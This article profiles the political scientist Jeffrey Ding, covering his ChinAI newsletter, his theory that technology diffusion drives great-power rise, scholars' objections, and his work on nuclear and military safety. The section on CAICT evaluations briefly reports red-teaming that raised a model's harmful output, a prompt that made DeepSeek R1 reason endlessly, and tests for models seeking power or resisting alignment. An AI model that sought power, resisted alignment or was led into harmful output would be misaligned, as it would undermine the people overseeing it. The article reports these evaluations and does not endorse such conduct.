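# Jeffrey Ding at George Washington University: ChinAI, technology diffusion and US–China AI policy

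## Ding's post at George Washington and the ChinAI newsletter

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technology changes the balance of power between states. He also writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on artificial intelligence, with commentary in English. Much of his academic work concerns general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, keep improving and have uses across most of the economy. Ding treats AI as one of them and argues that spreading such a technology matters more than inventing it. He presented this thesis at *Book Talk* (2024), an online event of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Both his research and his newsletter bear on export controls, which come up throughout the US debate about China. These US rules limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

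### Career, teaching and funding

Ding went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar and finished a doctorate in international relations there in 2021. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence then sponsored him for a postdoctoral year, 2021–2022, at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. His Stanford profile from that time, *Jeffrey Ding*, describes him as an "incoming" assistant professor at George Washington, and his CV dates the appointment from 2022. He was still an assistant professor in July 2026, according to the note at the foot of ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

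George Washington University's faculty page, *Jeffrey Ding*, lists two courses, one on emerging technology, AI and international politics and the other on the politics of China's innovation system. Ding is also a senior fellow in the Asia programme of a US think tank, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Jeffrey Ding*.

Some of his funding comes from philanthropies that support work on AI risk. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made Ding an early career fellow of its AI2050 programme in 2023. Its *Jeffrey Ding 2023 Early Career Fellow* lists his research problem as the risks and misuse of AI, and competition and cooperation between countries and companies. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) have also given him grants, and he sits on GovAI's board. These ties put him inside the AI safety field, which works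 to prevent serious harm from capable AI systems, although his training is in international relations.

### How ChinAI works

Ding started the newsletter in early 2018 because Chinese readers could follow Western work on AI more easily than English-speaking readers could follow Chinese work. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) observed that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two, whether a report on malicious uses of AI, a result from DeepMind or OpenAI, or an opinion piece by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this speed to a competitive and fast-growing Chinese science and technology press. English-speaking readers had no similar service for Chinese developments.

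In the podcast edition of *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes the approach as a bet that the people who know most about many AI questions in China are Chinese and are already writing about them in Chinese. ChinAI adds these texts to the on-the-ground reporting and background knowledge that journalists and China specialists provide. The texts come from government departments, think tanks, the established press and "self-media", a Chinese term for accounts that individuals or small teams run on platforms such as WeChat.

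A normal issue has one feature translation. Ding opens with brief context on who wrote the piece and how it relates to earlier issues, then gives a few takeaways with translated quotations. He sometimes prints the Chinese beside a phrase that is hard to translate. The full translation is in a separate online document, and the issue ends with four recommended links, mostly to research and journalism in English. Ding's own text is short, with recent audio narrations running about six to nine minutes.

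Every seven or eight issues, ChinAI runs a round-up called "Around the Horn", named after an American sports talk show. Issue #365, in July 2026, was the 26th. Ding previews ten articles from his usual sources, published in the past week or so, with a link to each Chinese original and a line on its outlet. Readers vote by email or in the comments, and he translates the winner for the following week. In ChinAI's *How AI is "Transforming" a Chinese University's Humanities Program*, Ding wrote that readers usually pick the most technical article, but that this time they had preferred a sociology professor's account of how AI was changing the humanities and social sciences at a roughly top-100 university.

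Everyone gets the same content, whether or not they pay. Ding compares the arrangement to the tipping models of the *Guardian* and Wikipedia. Readers who can afford a subscription keep the newsletter open to the rest and help pay contributors. The only privilege they get in return is extra weight in the vote.

Issue #184 of ChinAI, which marked the newsletter's fourth birthday, announced 10,000 subscribers. The faculty page gives 12,000+, the author page at ChinaFile 14,000+, and the most recent figure is 30,000+. These figures count people on a mailing list, and the faculty page gives no numbers to support its statement that they include the field's leading policymakers, scholars and journalists. Ding had mixed feelings about the growth. He defended "slow news" and unglamorous topics in #184, and wrote that newsletters dominated by a single, often male, voice can do harm if they get too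 big. On the newsletter's archive page from early June 2026, a more glamorous topic drew the most likes among the twelve issues from #350 to #361. Issue #360, an essay on Anthropic in Ding's own voice, had 68 likes, and the next most-liked issue had 28.

### Issue #351: CAICT's safety evaluations

The issue of 16 March 2026, on the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), shows how the method works. CAICT is a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China had no AI safety institute of the kind that the US and UK governments founded in late 2023. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), named CAICT as one of the most promising bodies for the US and UK institutes to talk to about evaluations.

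ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers a story that readers had picked in the previous week's round-up. CAICT had invited Chinese companies to register their models for its first tests of 2026, which it would run in June and July before issuing certificates and publicising the results. The announcement gave few details, so Ding translated a November 2025 CAICT report on earlier tests. He writes "safety/security" throughout because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The 2026 programme is correspondingly broad and includes models that write code, AI smartphones, the platforms on which companies develop large models, and automated security tools.

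In July 2025 CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, published an evaluation of 15 models from three leading Chinese developers: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It sorted them into four risk classes, rating one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium and two high. English-language readers would not easily have learned elsewhere that CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models medium risk or worse. The report gives the two high-risk models' scores on individual tests but does not name the models, and most of its other results are also anonymous. A company choosing between Qwen and GLM therefore cannot use the ranking, and an outside researcher cannot repeat the tests on the two high-risk models to check their rating.

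Three further findings concern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content risk because it appears in the steps before the answer. The report also describes an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to get it to misbehave. The rate tripled, but without the starting figure, that could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Finally, researchers at Peking University found that the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" made R1 reason without stopping, and that strings of random characters could do the same.

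In #351, Ding also withdrew his earlier claim that CAICT's AI safety benchmark was shrinking, because he had missed its detailed tests of coding models. He had made the claim in 2025, in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, after checking whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated. Only CAICT's had regular updates, but he thought its scope had narrowed. The first round in April 2024 had included questions on whether models sought power or leaned towards hostility to humanity, while the May 2025 update covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He repeated the claim in #343, ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

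The same issue links to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting to the government. If she is right, CAICT's tests matter more than their voluntary sign-up suggests. Ding has kept following them, and the round-up in #365 includes CAICT's results for the second quarter of 2026, on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The agents' written output was generally under control, apart from some hallucination, but they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas.

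### Compute, classrooms and DeepSeek

CAICT is close to government, but many other issues of ChinAI draw on the business side of Chinese AI. *China's Compute Year in Review* (#348) translates a review of 2025 by Yilun Liu of Leiphone, a technology news site. Early that year, reports described hospitals, local governments and the military in China rapidly adopting DeepSeek's models. Ding points out that few people asked how they were doing it. They were using "all-in-one machines", servers sold with the model already installed, and the boom was over within four months. Some machines ran only distilled versions of the model, which are smaller and weaker, and updating the software was difficult without new hardware. Vendors wanted quick sales and many buyers wanted publicity. Companies that looked into running the system often found they lacked the skills to maintain it and gave up. The case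 is relevant to Ding's interest in how technologies spread because a count of installations in early 2025 would have badly overstated how much use buyers were getting from the machines.

In the review, Liu also describes fraud in the leasing of computing power. In one scheme, providers split a project among themselves, and a firm that did 20% of the work booked 100% of the revenue to push up its share price. Liu also writes that the Chinese chip start-ups now going public are competing with Nvidia's 4090, which companies use for inference (running a finished model), rather than with the more advanced chips used to train new models. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, aims for China to meet more than 70% of its own needs across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.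 The difference between inference and training chips matters for judging the export controls, because progress on inference chips would count towards that figure and still leave Chinese developers short of chips for training.

The same distinction matters in the coverage of DeepSeek. The company released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, and Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported it in *Fortune* under a headline that cited "full support" from Huawei chips. Three days later, ChinAI #356, "DeepSeek as Road Builder", carried two Chinese commentaries on the release and a table comparing how companies had reduced the computing power and memory their models use on long texts. By July, some outlets were claiming that the latest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu had been trained entirely on Chinese chips. Ding wrote in ChinAI #365 that this was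 simply untrue, but that the description did fit LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan trained on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

Other issues have little to do with the race between companies. The main text of #357, "Under the Camera's Gaze, I Changed from a University Lecturer into a 'Performer'", is about AI surveillance in Chinese universities. A month earlier, on 6 April 2026, Ding marked the newsletter's eighth year in #353 by listing eight things he had learned about China's AI ecosystem over the previous twelve months. That issue links back to #343 and the CAICT governance report.

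### Selection, sources and pace

Readers vote only on a list that Ding has drawn up, and in most weeks there is no vote. Another person would choose differently. AI Safety in China, another English-language newsletter, covered a CAICT report that contained the coding results and highlighted its passages on "frontier risks", such as models that resist alignment or develop self-awareness. Ding's takeaways in #351 don't mention these risks. He told readers that he had read only half of the 40-page document by then. His recommended links also reflect his professional connections. In #348 he praises two reports from GovAI, where he sits on the board.

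The newsletter's sources have their own biases. Six of the ten articles in #365 come from technology or business outlets, and one, the CAICT results, comes from a government body. Trade reporters know what things cost and which products failed, and an official source would be unlikely to have disclosed the leasing fraud. But trade reporters also depend on people with something to sell. In #348, the evidence that Chinese inference chips will find large-scale customers comes from a single project manager at a leasing company, who says the firm will "definitely" use them although it is still in talks with a chipmaker. Ding usually tells readers what kind of outlet an article comes from, and in #365 he admits that there is one outlet he has not read closely. These descriptions can't make up for what Chinese authors are not allowed to publish, so the newsletter's reliance on local knowledge works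 least well on subjects the authorities consider sensitive.

Ding calls the translations "(sometimes) weekly". Between #10 in May 2018 and #352 in March 2026 he published about five issues every six weeks, and in the spring of 2026 he missed only one week in twelve. That is a lot for one person with a full-time academic job, and the issues contain some small mistakes. For example, #348 introduces four Chinese chip start-ups but names only three.

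## Diffusion theory and the measurement of China's technological power

Some Chinese companies that looked into running DeepSeek on their own servers in 2025 gave up because they lacked the skills to maintain it. Ding's academic work concerns the same problem at the scale of whole countries. He distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to introduce new technologies first, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt technologies across its economy, wherever they come from. In his 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding accepts that the two often go together. A country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and imported technology is hard to use without the practical knowledge of the people who developed it. But adoption also depends on trade,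 education and the institutions that help companies share technology, so a country can innovate well without adopting technology widely. Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity.

Ding thinks diffusion capacity is often a better guide to long-term growth than innovation capacity. He cites an estimate that rich countries owe 93% of their productivity gains to knowledge from abroad. He also cites the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that research spending and patenting tracked later productivity less well than measures of how widely information about new products had spread. His claim is about economic growth, and he allows that innovation may deserve more weight for prestige, military power and control of supply chains.

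### The argument against leading-sector theory

Ding set out the full argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which won a prize for the best book in international relations. He argues against leading-sector theory, the view that states rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. In a podcast for ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he gave the theory's standard examples: British cotton textiles in the first industrial revolution, German chemicals in the second, and cars and consumer electronics in the later rivalry between the US and Japan. According to the theory, a country gains most early on, while it has a near-monopoly, and should prioritize elite research and keeping its best technology from leaking out.

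Ding's own explanation starts from general-purpose technologies. Their effects arrive slowly because they need further inventions to reach their full value. An inventor built an electrical generator in 1871, but American industry did not widely electrify until decades later (IMF review, 2024).

The process has three stages. First, a general-purpose technology appears, usually in several advanced economies at about the same time, so inventing it gives no country a lasting, decisive lead. Then companies in one sector after another adapt it to their own work, which requires many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. Ding calls the education and training systems that supply these engineers "skill infrastructure". It included mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the third. Finally, often decades after the invention,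 productivity rises across the economy. The country that has spread the technology most widely grows faster than its rivals for long enough to change the balance of power.

The two theories therefore differ on when growth should come and how many industries should share in it, and Ding tests them against three historical contests. He attributes Britain's rise to mechanisation across many industries, whereas the leading-sector explanation would be cotton and iron. In the US case he gives most weight to machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japanese companies led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s, so on leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the US, but it did not. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, FAI's review of the book, Ding's explanation is that the US had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists and used computers in more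 of its economy. Ding also runs a statistical test on a wider group of countries, comparing their training in software engineering with how far they computerised.

### German chemistry and American chemical engineering

The chemical industry is the clearest example of an inventor losing out to an adopter. Before the First World War, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities trained the chemists who invented them. Ding argues that the US gained more than Germany because it applied basic chemical processes in many industries. Leading-sector theorists instead treat Germany's dominance of chemicals as a model of how a state rises. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review roundtable in *Asia Policy*, mentions the case only in passing.

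The Americans did this by creating a new profession. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a degree course in chemical engineering in 1888, and in 1915 the consultant Arthur D. Little gave the field its central idea, "unit operations", which divided chemical manufacturing into a small number of steps common to many products, such as distilling, filtering, drying and crystallising. An engineer who understood distillation could use it in an oil refinery or a distillery, so the same training served many industries. German companies usually paired research chemists with mechanical engineers to scale up a particular product. This worked very well for dyes, but the knowledge was harder to apply in other industries, and German universities took decades longer to build an equivalent discipline.

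Chemical engineering can show how a country gains more from a science than the country that leads in it, but it came too late to explain much of the American rise. On his *Research* page, Ding places the US overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Little set out unit operations only in 1915. That part of the argument therefore depends on machine tools, which spread through US industry in the nineteenth century.

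### Measuring the diffusion deficit

Ding (2024) used the theory to assess present-day China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. His precedent is the Soviet Union, which he describes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and US officials worried that it was producing twice as many science PhDs as the US. Many observers saw it as a rising technological power, but a comparison of nine areas of technology ranked it best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them across the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that the average Soviet technology in use did not match that of the US or Western Europe in any major industry. Soviet productivity growth had slowed by the 1970s. The comparison with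 China is limited to symptoms, since Soviet factories followed a central plan and Chinese companies compete with one another.

To look for the same symptoms in China, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries on roughly 80 indicators by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. He sorted indicators from the index into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies, while diffusion capacity included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

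| Country | Average rank, innovation capacity | Average rank, diffusion capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 places |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 places |

China ranks 20.3 places behind the US on diffusion but only 1.9 places behind on innovation, so an analyst who looked only at innovation would call them near equals. The US also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so a gap between a country's two rankings does not by itself show that it has a problem. Ding's evidence for a Chinese diffusion deficit is that China's gap is more than twice as wide as the US's, but he has no fixed threshold at which a gap becomes a deficit.

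Size may explain part of both gaps. A very large country usually has three strong universities and three companies with big research budgets, however the rest of its economy is doing, while diffusion depends more on ordinary companies and workers. Income also complicates the comparison. According to WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023), China came first overall among 33 upper-middle-income countries. An average rank of 47 on diffusion might be respectable at that income level, in which case China's gap would reflect unusually strong innovation more than unusually weak adoption. Comparing China with Brazil, Mexico or Malaysia would help to separate these two explanations in a way that comparing it only with the US cannot.

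Averaging ranks also has weaknesses. Ranks record the order of countries but not the distance between them, so a fall of ten places could mean a large or trivial difference in performance. The average is also sensitive to a single bad result. With ten indicators, a fall from 20th to 120th on one would move the average by ten places. The results also depend heavily on how Ding sorted the indicators. Links between businesses and universities help companies adopt technology and researchers invent it, so another analyst could reasonably put them in the other group.

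These averages come from the 2020 edition. Later editions are an uncertain guide to whether the gap has since closed, because WIPO warns that data availability and changes to its model affect comparisons between years. China's overall ranking rose from 14th in 2020 to 11th in 2024 (WIPO, 2024), but this does not show whether the gap has closed, because the ranking combines the measures Ding wants to separate.

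His other evidence is more direct but older. The International Telecommunication Union's 2017 report measured access to and use of information and communications technology, and Ding gives China's rank as 83rd, 67 places behind the US. He cited this rank in his 2023 testimony and again, in the present tense, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay of September 2024. By then the figure was seven years old and predated generative AI and much of China's recent spending on digital infrastructure.

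The same essay lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. Ding's sources for this in the testimony date from 2019 and 2020, and China has since overtaken the US in robot density. The International Federation of Robotics counted 470 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2023, against 295 in the US. These figures cover only factories, and adoption of the cloud computing, smart sensors and industrial software also on his lists may have changed differently.

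For AI, Ding counts a university as able to train average engineers if it employs at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021 the US had 159 such universities and China had 29. The measure fits his argument about diffusion badly, because conference papers are a sign of research strength, which he elsewhere treats as part of innovation, and a college could teach students to apply AI without publishing any. The figures also come too early to capture a big change in Chinese education. The Ministry of Education approved an AI major in 2018, and its first students would have graduated only around 2022 or 2023. Ding wrote in 2023 that it was too soon to judge these programmes.

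His figures on joint research are stronger evidence. From 2015 to 2019, the US produced more than twice as many AI papers co-written by university and industry researchers as China did. China's state news agency named weak exchange between universities and industry as one of five main shortcomings in the country's AI workforce. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he also lists regulatory obstacles as a cause.

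### Objections from other scholars

The reviewers in the *Asia Policy* roundtable mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, doubts that Ding's alternative is much help to people making decisions now. If nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, he writes, the theory works only in retrospect. Green technology, for example, might turn out to have wider uses than AI and need different institutions to spread it. Ding replies that researchers have made progress in identifying these technologies early. The economist Sergio Petralia, for instance, counts the technical classes covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. A wide spread suggests a general-purpose technology before its full economic effects arrive. This partly answers the objection, but a patent shows only that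 someone has thought of a use, while the theory depends on companies adopting it.

Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". He argues that adopting a new technology creates winners and losers, and that few politicians will make sacrifices now for a gain decades later. Ding concedes that the politics needs more study. As a possible starting point, he observes that a policy to dominate one industry has a small group of beneficiaries with strong reason to lobby for it, whereas the benefits of better technical training are spread over many people. He suggests that decentralised systems of science and education may handle this problem better. On politicians' short horizons, he cites the workforce programmes in the US CHIPS and Science Act as a long-term investment that Congress did make. He is less patient with the complaint that his findings are hard to apply. He writes that his job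 was to explain how technological revolutions affect great powers, and that acting on the answer is up to policymakers.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raise a more serious difficulty for the theory. They want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions make skill infrastructure effective, rather than infer it from a technology's spread. Ding agrees that he has not done this. He says the form keeps changing, from evening lectures to university degrees, while the function of widening the pool of engineers stays the same. But if a training system counts as effective only once the technology has spread, no case could contradict the theory. His count of universities, though flawed, is a measure he can take in advance. Wei and Solingen also point out that governments sometimes block diffusion on purpose, and cite efforts by the Trump administration and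 Congress to hold back renewable energy.

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, questions the lessons Ding draws from Japan. Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch the US because, with about a third of the US population, it would have needed three times the American income per head to match the size of the US economy. China has four times the US population, so it needs only a quarter of American income per head. Ding considers Japan a real challenger. He puts its population at about half the American figure and notes that in the early 1990s its economy reached 71% of the size of the US economy and its income per head about 85% of the US level. China's economy is now around 65% of the size of the US economy, and its efficiency is much further behind.

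Kang and Ding are partly talking about different things, since Kang is interested in the total size of an economy and Ding in size combined with efficiency. Ding cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies GDP by GDP per head. On that measure, if China matched American GDP with a quarter of the income per head, it would have a quarter of American power. Kang would say that it had caught up. Ding's figures show that China has not overtaken the US on either definition, but they don't rule out its doing so on Kang's.

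Kang makes another point that Ding does not address in his reply. The book reports that 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 came from total factor productivity, meaning growth that extra workers, capital and education do not explain. China was far behind the technological frontier for most of that time, and much of this gain probably came from adopting existing methods from elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with a lasting weakness in diffusion, although absorbing mature foreign technology and spreading AI may require different skills.

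### Whether the deficit still holds

The strongest reason to think that China's position has improved is its free AI models. In *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg that Chinese developers were betting on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and adapt, to get AI adopted quickly across the national economy. A small manufacturer can run such a model without paying its developer a licence fee. Ding appeared on the Sinica podcast in March 2025 to discuss whether open models were closing the deficit. In the episode, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), he said that technological leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on having the best channels from it to places like Iowa City, his home town. By that standard, a good free model does little for a country's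 technological leadership until companies outside the big technology centres can use it.

Early enthusiasm for DeepSeek is a poor guide to diffusion. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race*, by a commentator who had chaired AI conferences in China, suggests that companies there put AI to use faster than American ones, and cites the many Chinese hospitals that adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks. But the boom in ready-made DeepSeek servers ended within four months. In the roundtable, Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks more generally who decides what counts as successful uptake, and by what measure. Officials and vendors both have reasons to report an installation as a success.

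China's main policy for spreading AI is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council, its cabinet, issued in August 2025 to bring AI into industry, research, consumer services and government. It set targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan shows that Beijing now treats diffusion as a goal in its own right, which weakens the charge that it cares only about breakthroughs. But a penetration target that includes phones and other consumer devices could be met without much change in how companies work. American adoption was not high in 2025 either. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey that summer, just under a tenth of companies said they used AI to produce goods or services. A proper comparison would require a Chinese survey that put the same question to a similar range of companies.

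Some economists reach Ding's conclusion about China for different reasons. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, blame weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation. A company with spare capacity and falling prices has little reason to invest in new methods, however many engineers it could hire. If Guo and Xu are right, China could build excellent skill infrastructure and still adopt AI slowly, so slow adoption alone would not confirm Ding's explanation.

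AI may also change how much skill infrastructure matters. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. AI systems now do a lot of software engineering, the skill whose scarcity was expected to slow adoption, and a company that can use them to install and adapt AI needs fewer engineers of its own. This would weaken the American advantage that Ding identifies, and it is one reason people disagree about how fast AI will spread. In an early 2026 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" in which AI spreads through the economy over decades.

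## Research on safety cooperation and technological accidents

If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as Ding expects, many more companies and armed forces will run systems that can fail. Three of his papers are about how states and industries have dealt with the dangers of earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, military software, and China's nuclear power, aviation and chemical industries.

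### Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024), Ding asks why the US has helped some nuclear states prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions but refused to help others. An explosion in any country would endanger the rest, so a state with better safeguards seems to have good reason to share them. He compares four cases, using archives and interviews with senior people.

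| Recipient | Period | Safety and security technology | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Earlier scholars explained this mixed record by the motives of the state that has the technology. Its leaders may fear that helping a rival will hurt them politically or spread knowledge of how to build weapons. Ding argues that the technology also limits what a state can share. Engineers can pass on a simple device by describing how it works, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. To transfer it, scientists from both countries have to work together closely, and they risk giving away secrets. They therefore need a good deal of trust, which they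 build through technical cooperation.

The Soviet case shows how little trust is needed to share a simple safety device. A permissive action link (PAL) prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the US shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accident that might escalate, and early PALs were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could design a lock for their own warheads without examining an American weapon or giving Americans access to a Soviet one. This happened during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, when relations between the two countries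 were near their worst.

Sharing a safeguard that is part of a warhead's design takes more than a description, because adapting it means discussing the design. American and Russian scientists managed to cooperate on complex technologies through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which Ding follows from 1994 to 2007, but China and Pakistan got no such help.

The older explanation still accounts for much of this. After the Soviet collapse, the US had unusually strong reasons to worry about Russian warheads. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the first year of Ding's case, and helping it would have looked like a reward. For both Russia and Pakistan, motives and trust predict the same outcome. The Soviet case is better evidence that a bad political climate need not prevent sharing, but it involved a simple technology, so it can't show that trust makes it possible to share complex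 ones. A harder test would be a state that the US badly wanted to help but couldn't because the two countries' scientists did not trust each other.

Events in China after 1999 support both explanations. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces scientific cooperation back to the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on security against terrorists. The programme built on long relationships between scientists, as Ding would expect. But the two governments also jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, and according to NTI, a US nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has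 since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026. The centre and the personal contacts had survived, so the obstacle to official cooperation was political.

### Military accidents that begin in software design

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, asks how software contributes to military accidents. Two theories dominate the subject. "Normal accidents" theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and "tightly coupled", so that a small fault quickly sets off others. Scholars of "high reliability organisations" reply that some organisations manage such systems safely by learning from failures and letting experienced operators depart from procedure. Ding objects that both camps begin their analysis when a system enters service, after officials and contractors have made most of the important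 safety decisions. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90% of those decisions at the concept stage.

His own explanation is the "waterfall" model of development. The military specifies its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. This raises the risk of accidents in three ways:

- Operators get confusing displays and controls.
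- Developers don't find out how people will use the system in the field. Before a Scud missile killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia in the Gulf War, specialists knew that the Patriot missile defence system lost precision when it ran for a long time. They had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would go so long without a reboot.
- Problems that do come up in testing stay in the system, because fixing them would mean reworking the design.

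Ding's account of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, begins in the mid-1970s, when the American electronics company RCA was developing Aegis, the combat system the ship would later carry. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier combat systems, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, and the Pentagon's software standard restricted how far designers and users could revise them together.

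Aegis was therefore deployed without the indicator. To tell whether a plane was climbing, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their head, on a scratch pad or on a calculator. Testing was unlikely to expose the problem, because crews could roughly predict where and when mock attacks would come. In the Strait of Hormuz, the crew had four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. They mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Aegis data correctly showed it climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the ship fired two missiles. The Defense Department's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

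Normal accidents theorists have a good alternative explanation for the mistaken report. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received data on a plane that really was descending. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this danger and added an alert. That is reasonable, but it makes Jaffe's lost argument less important, because if the crew were looking at the wrong plane, his indicator would only have shown that it was losing height. The crew's inexperience also mattered, and one officer reportedly used the screen meant for directing the ship's weapons to hold sticky notes.

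Ding chose the *Vincennes*, three Patriot friendly fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 and the 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain* as demanding tests of his theory because analysts usually explain them by complexity or poor training. But all of these cases are failures, so they can't show how often waterfall projects produce safe systems. For comparison, he adds a success from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's in-house software unit, which develops its tools through repeated testing with users. One of its tools scheduled flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When it struggled with the traffic, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, with users' help. But the operation lasted only 17 days, and a failure would probably have diverted a plane rather than shot one down. Ding also acknowledges that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command and control.

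### China's record in aviation and nuclear power

"Reputation Collectives", which Ding and Dennis Li published in the *Review of International Political Economy* in 2026, starts from the puzzle that China's civil aviation and nuclear power industries are remarkably safe, even though many analysts think China is the most likely source of a major accident with an emerging technology. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China often leads the world on measures of safety in these industries.

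Ding and Li's explanation applies to industries in which one company's accident damages the reputation of all the others. Companies with good safety records then have a selfish reason to help the least safe one. Through an international association, they subsidise its safety improvements and apply peer pressure. They also protect it from public naming and shaming, which presumably makes it more willing to admit problems. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which power companies founded after the Chernobyl disaster, works much like this. Its members inspect each other's plants and keep the reports confidential.

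The main rival theory concerns "certification clubs", which set strict standards and deny the benefits of membership to companies that fall short, so that membership is a mark of quality. Under this theory, a club should exclude a company with a poor record until it improves, whereas the theory of shared reputation implies that the other companies need it as a member.

Ding and Li compare how associations deal with Chinese companies in nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals. A reactor accident in one country can turn voters elsewhere against nuclear power, and a plane crash can frighten passengers of other airlines. But chemical companies sell many different products, and a buyer can blame one plant without avoiding the whole industry.

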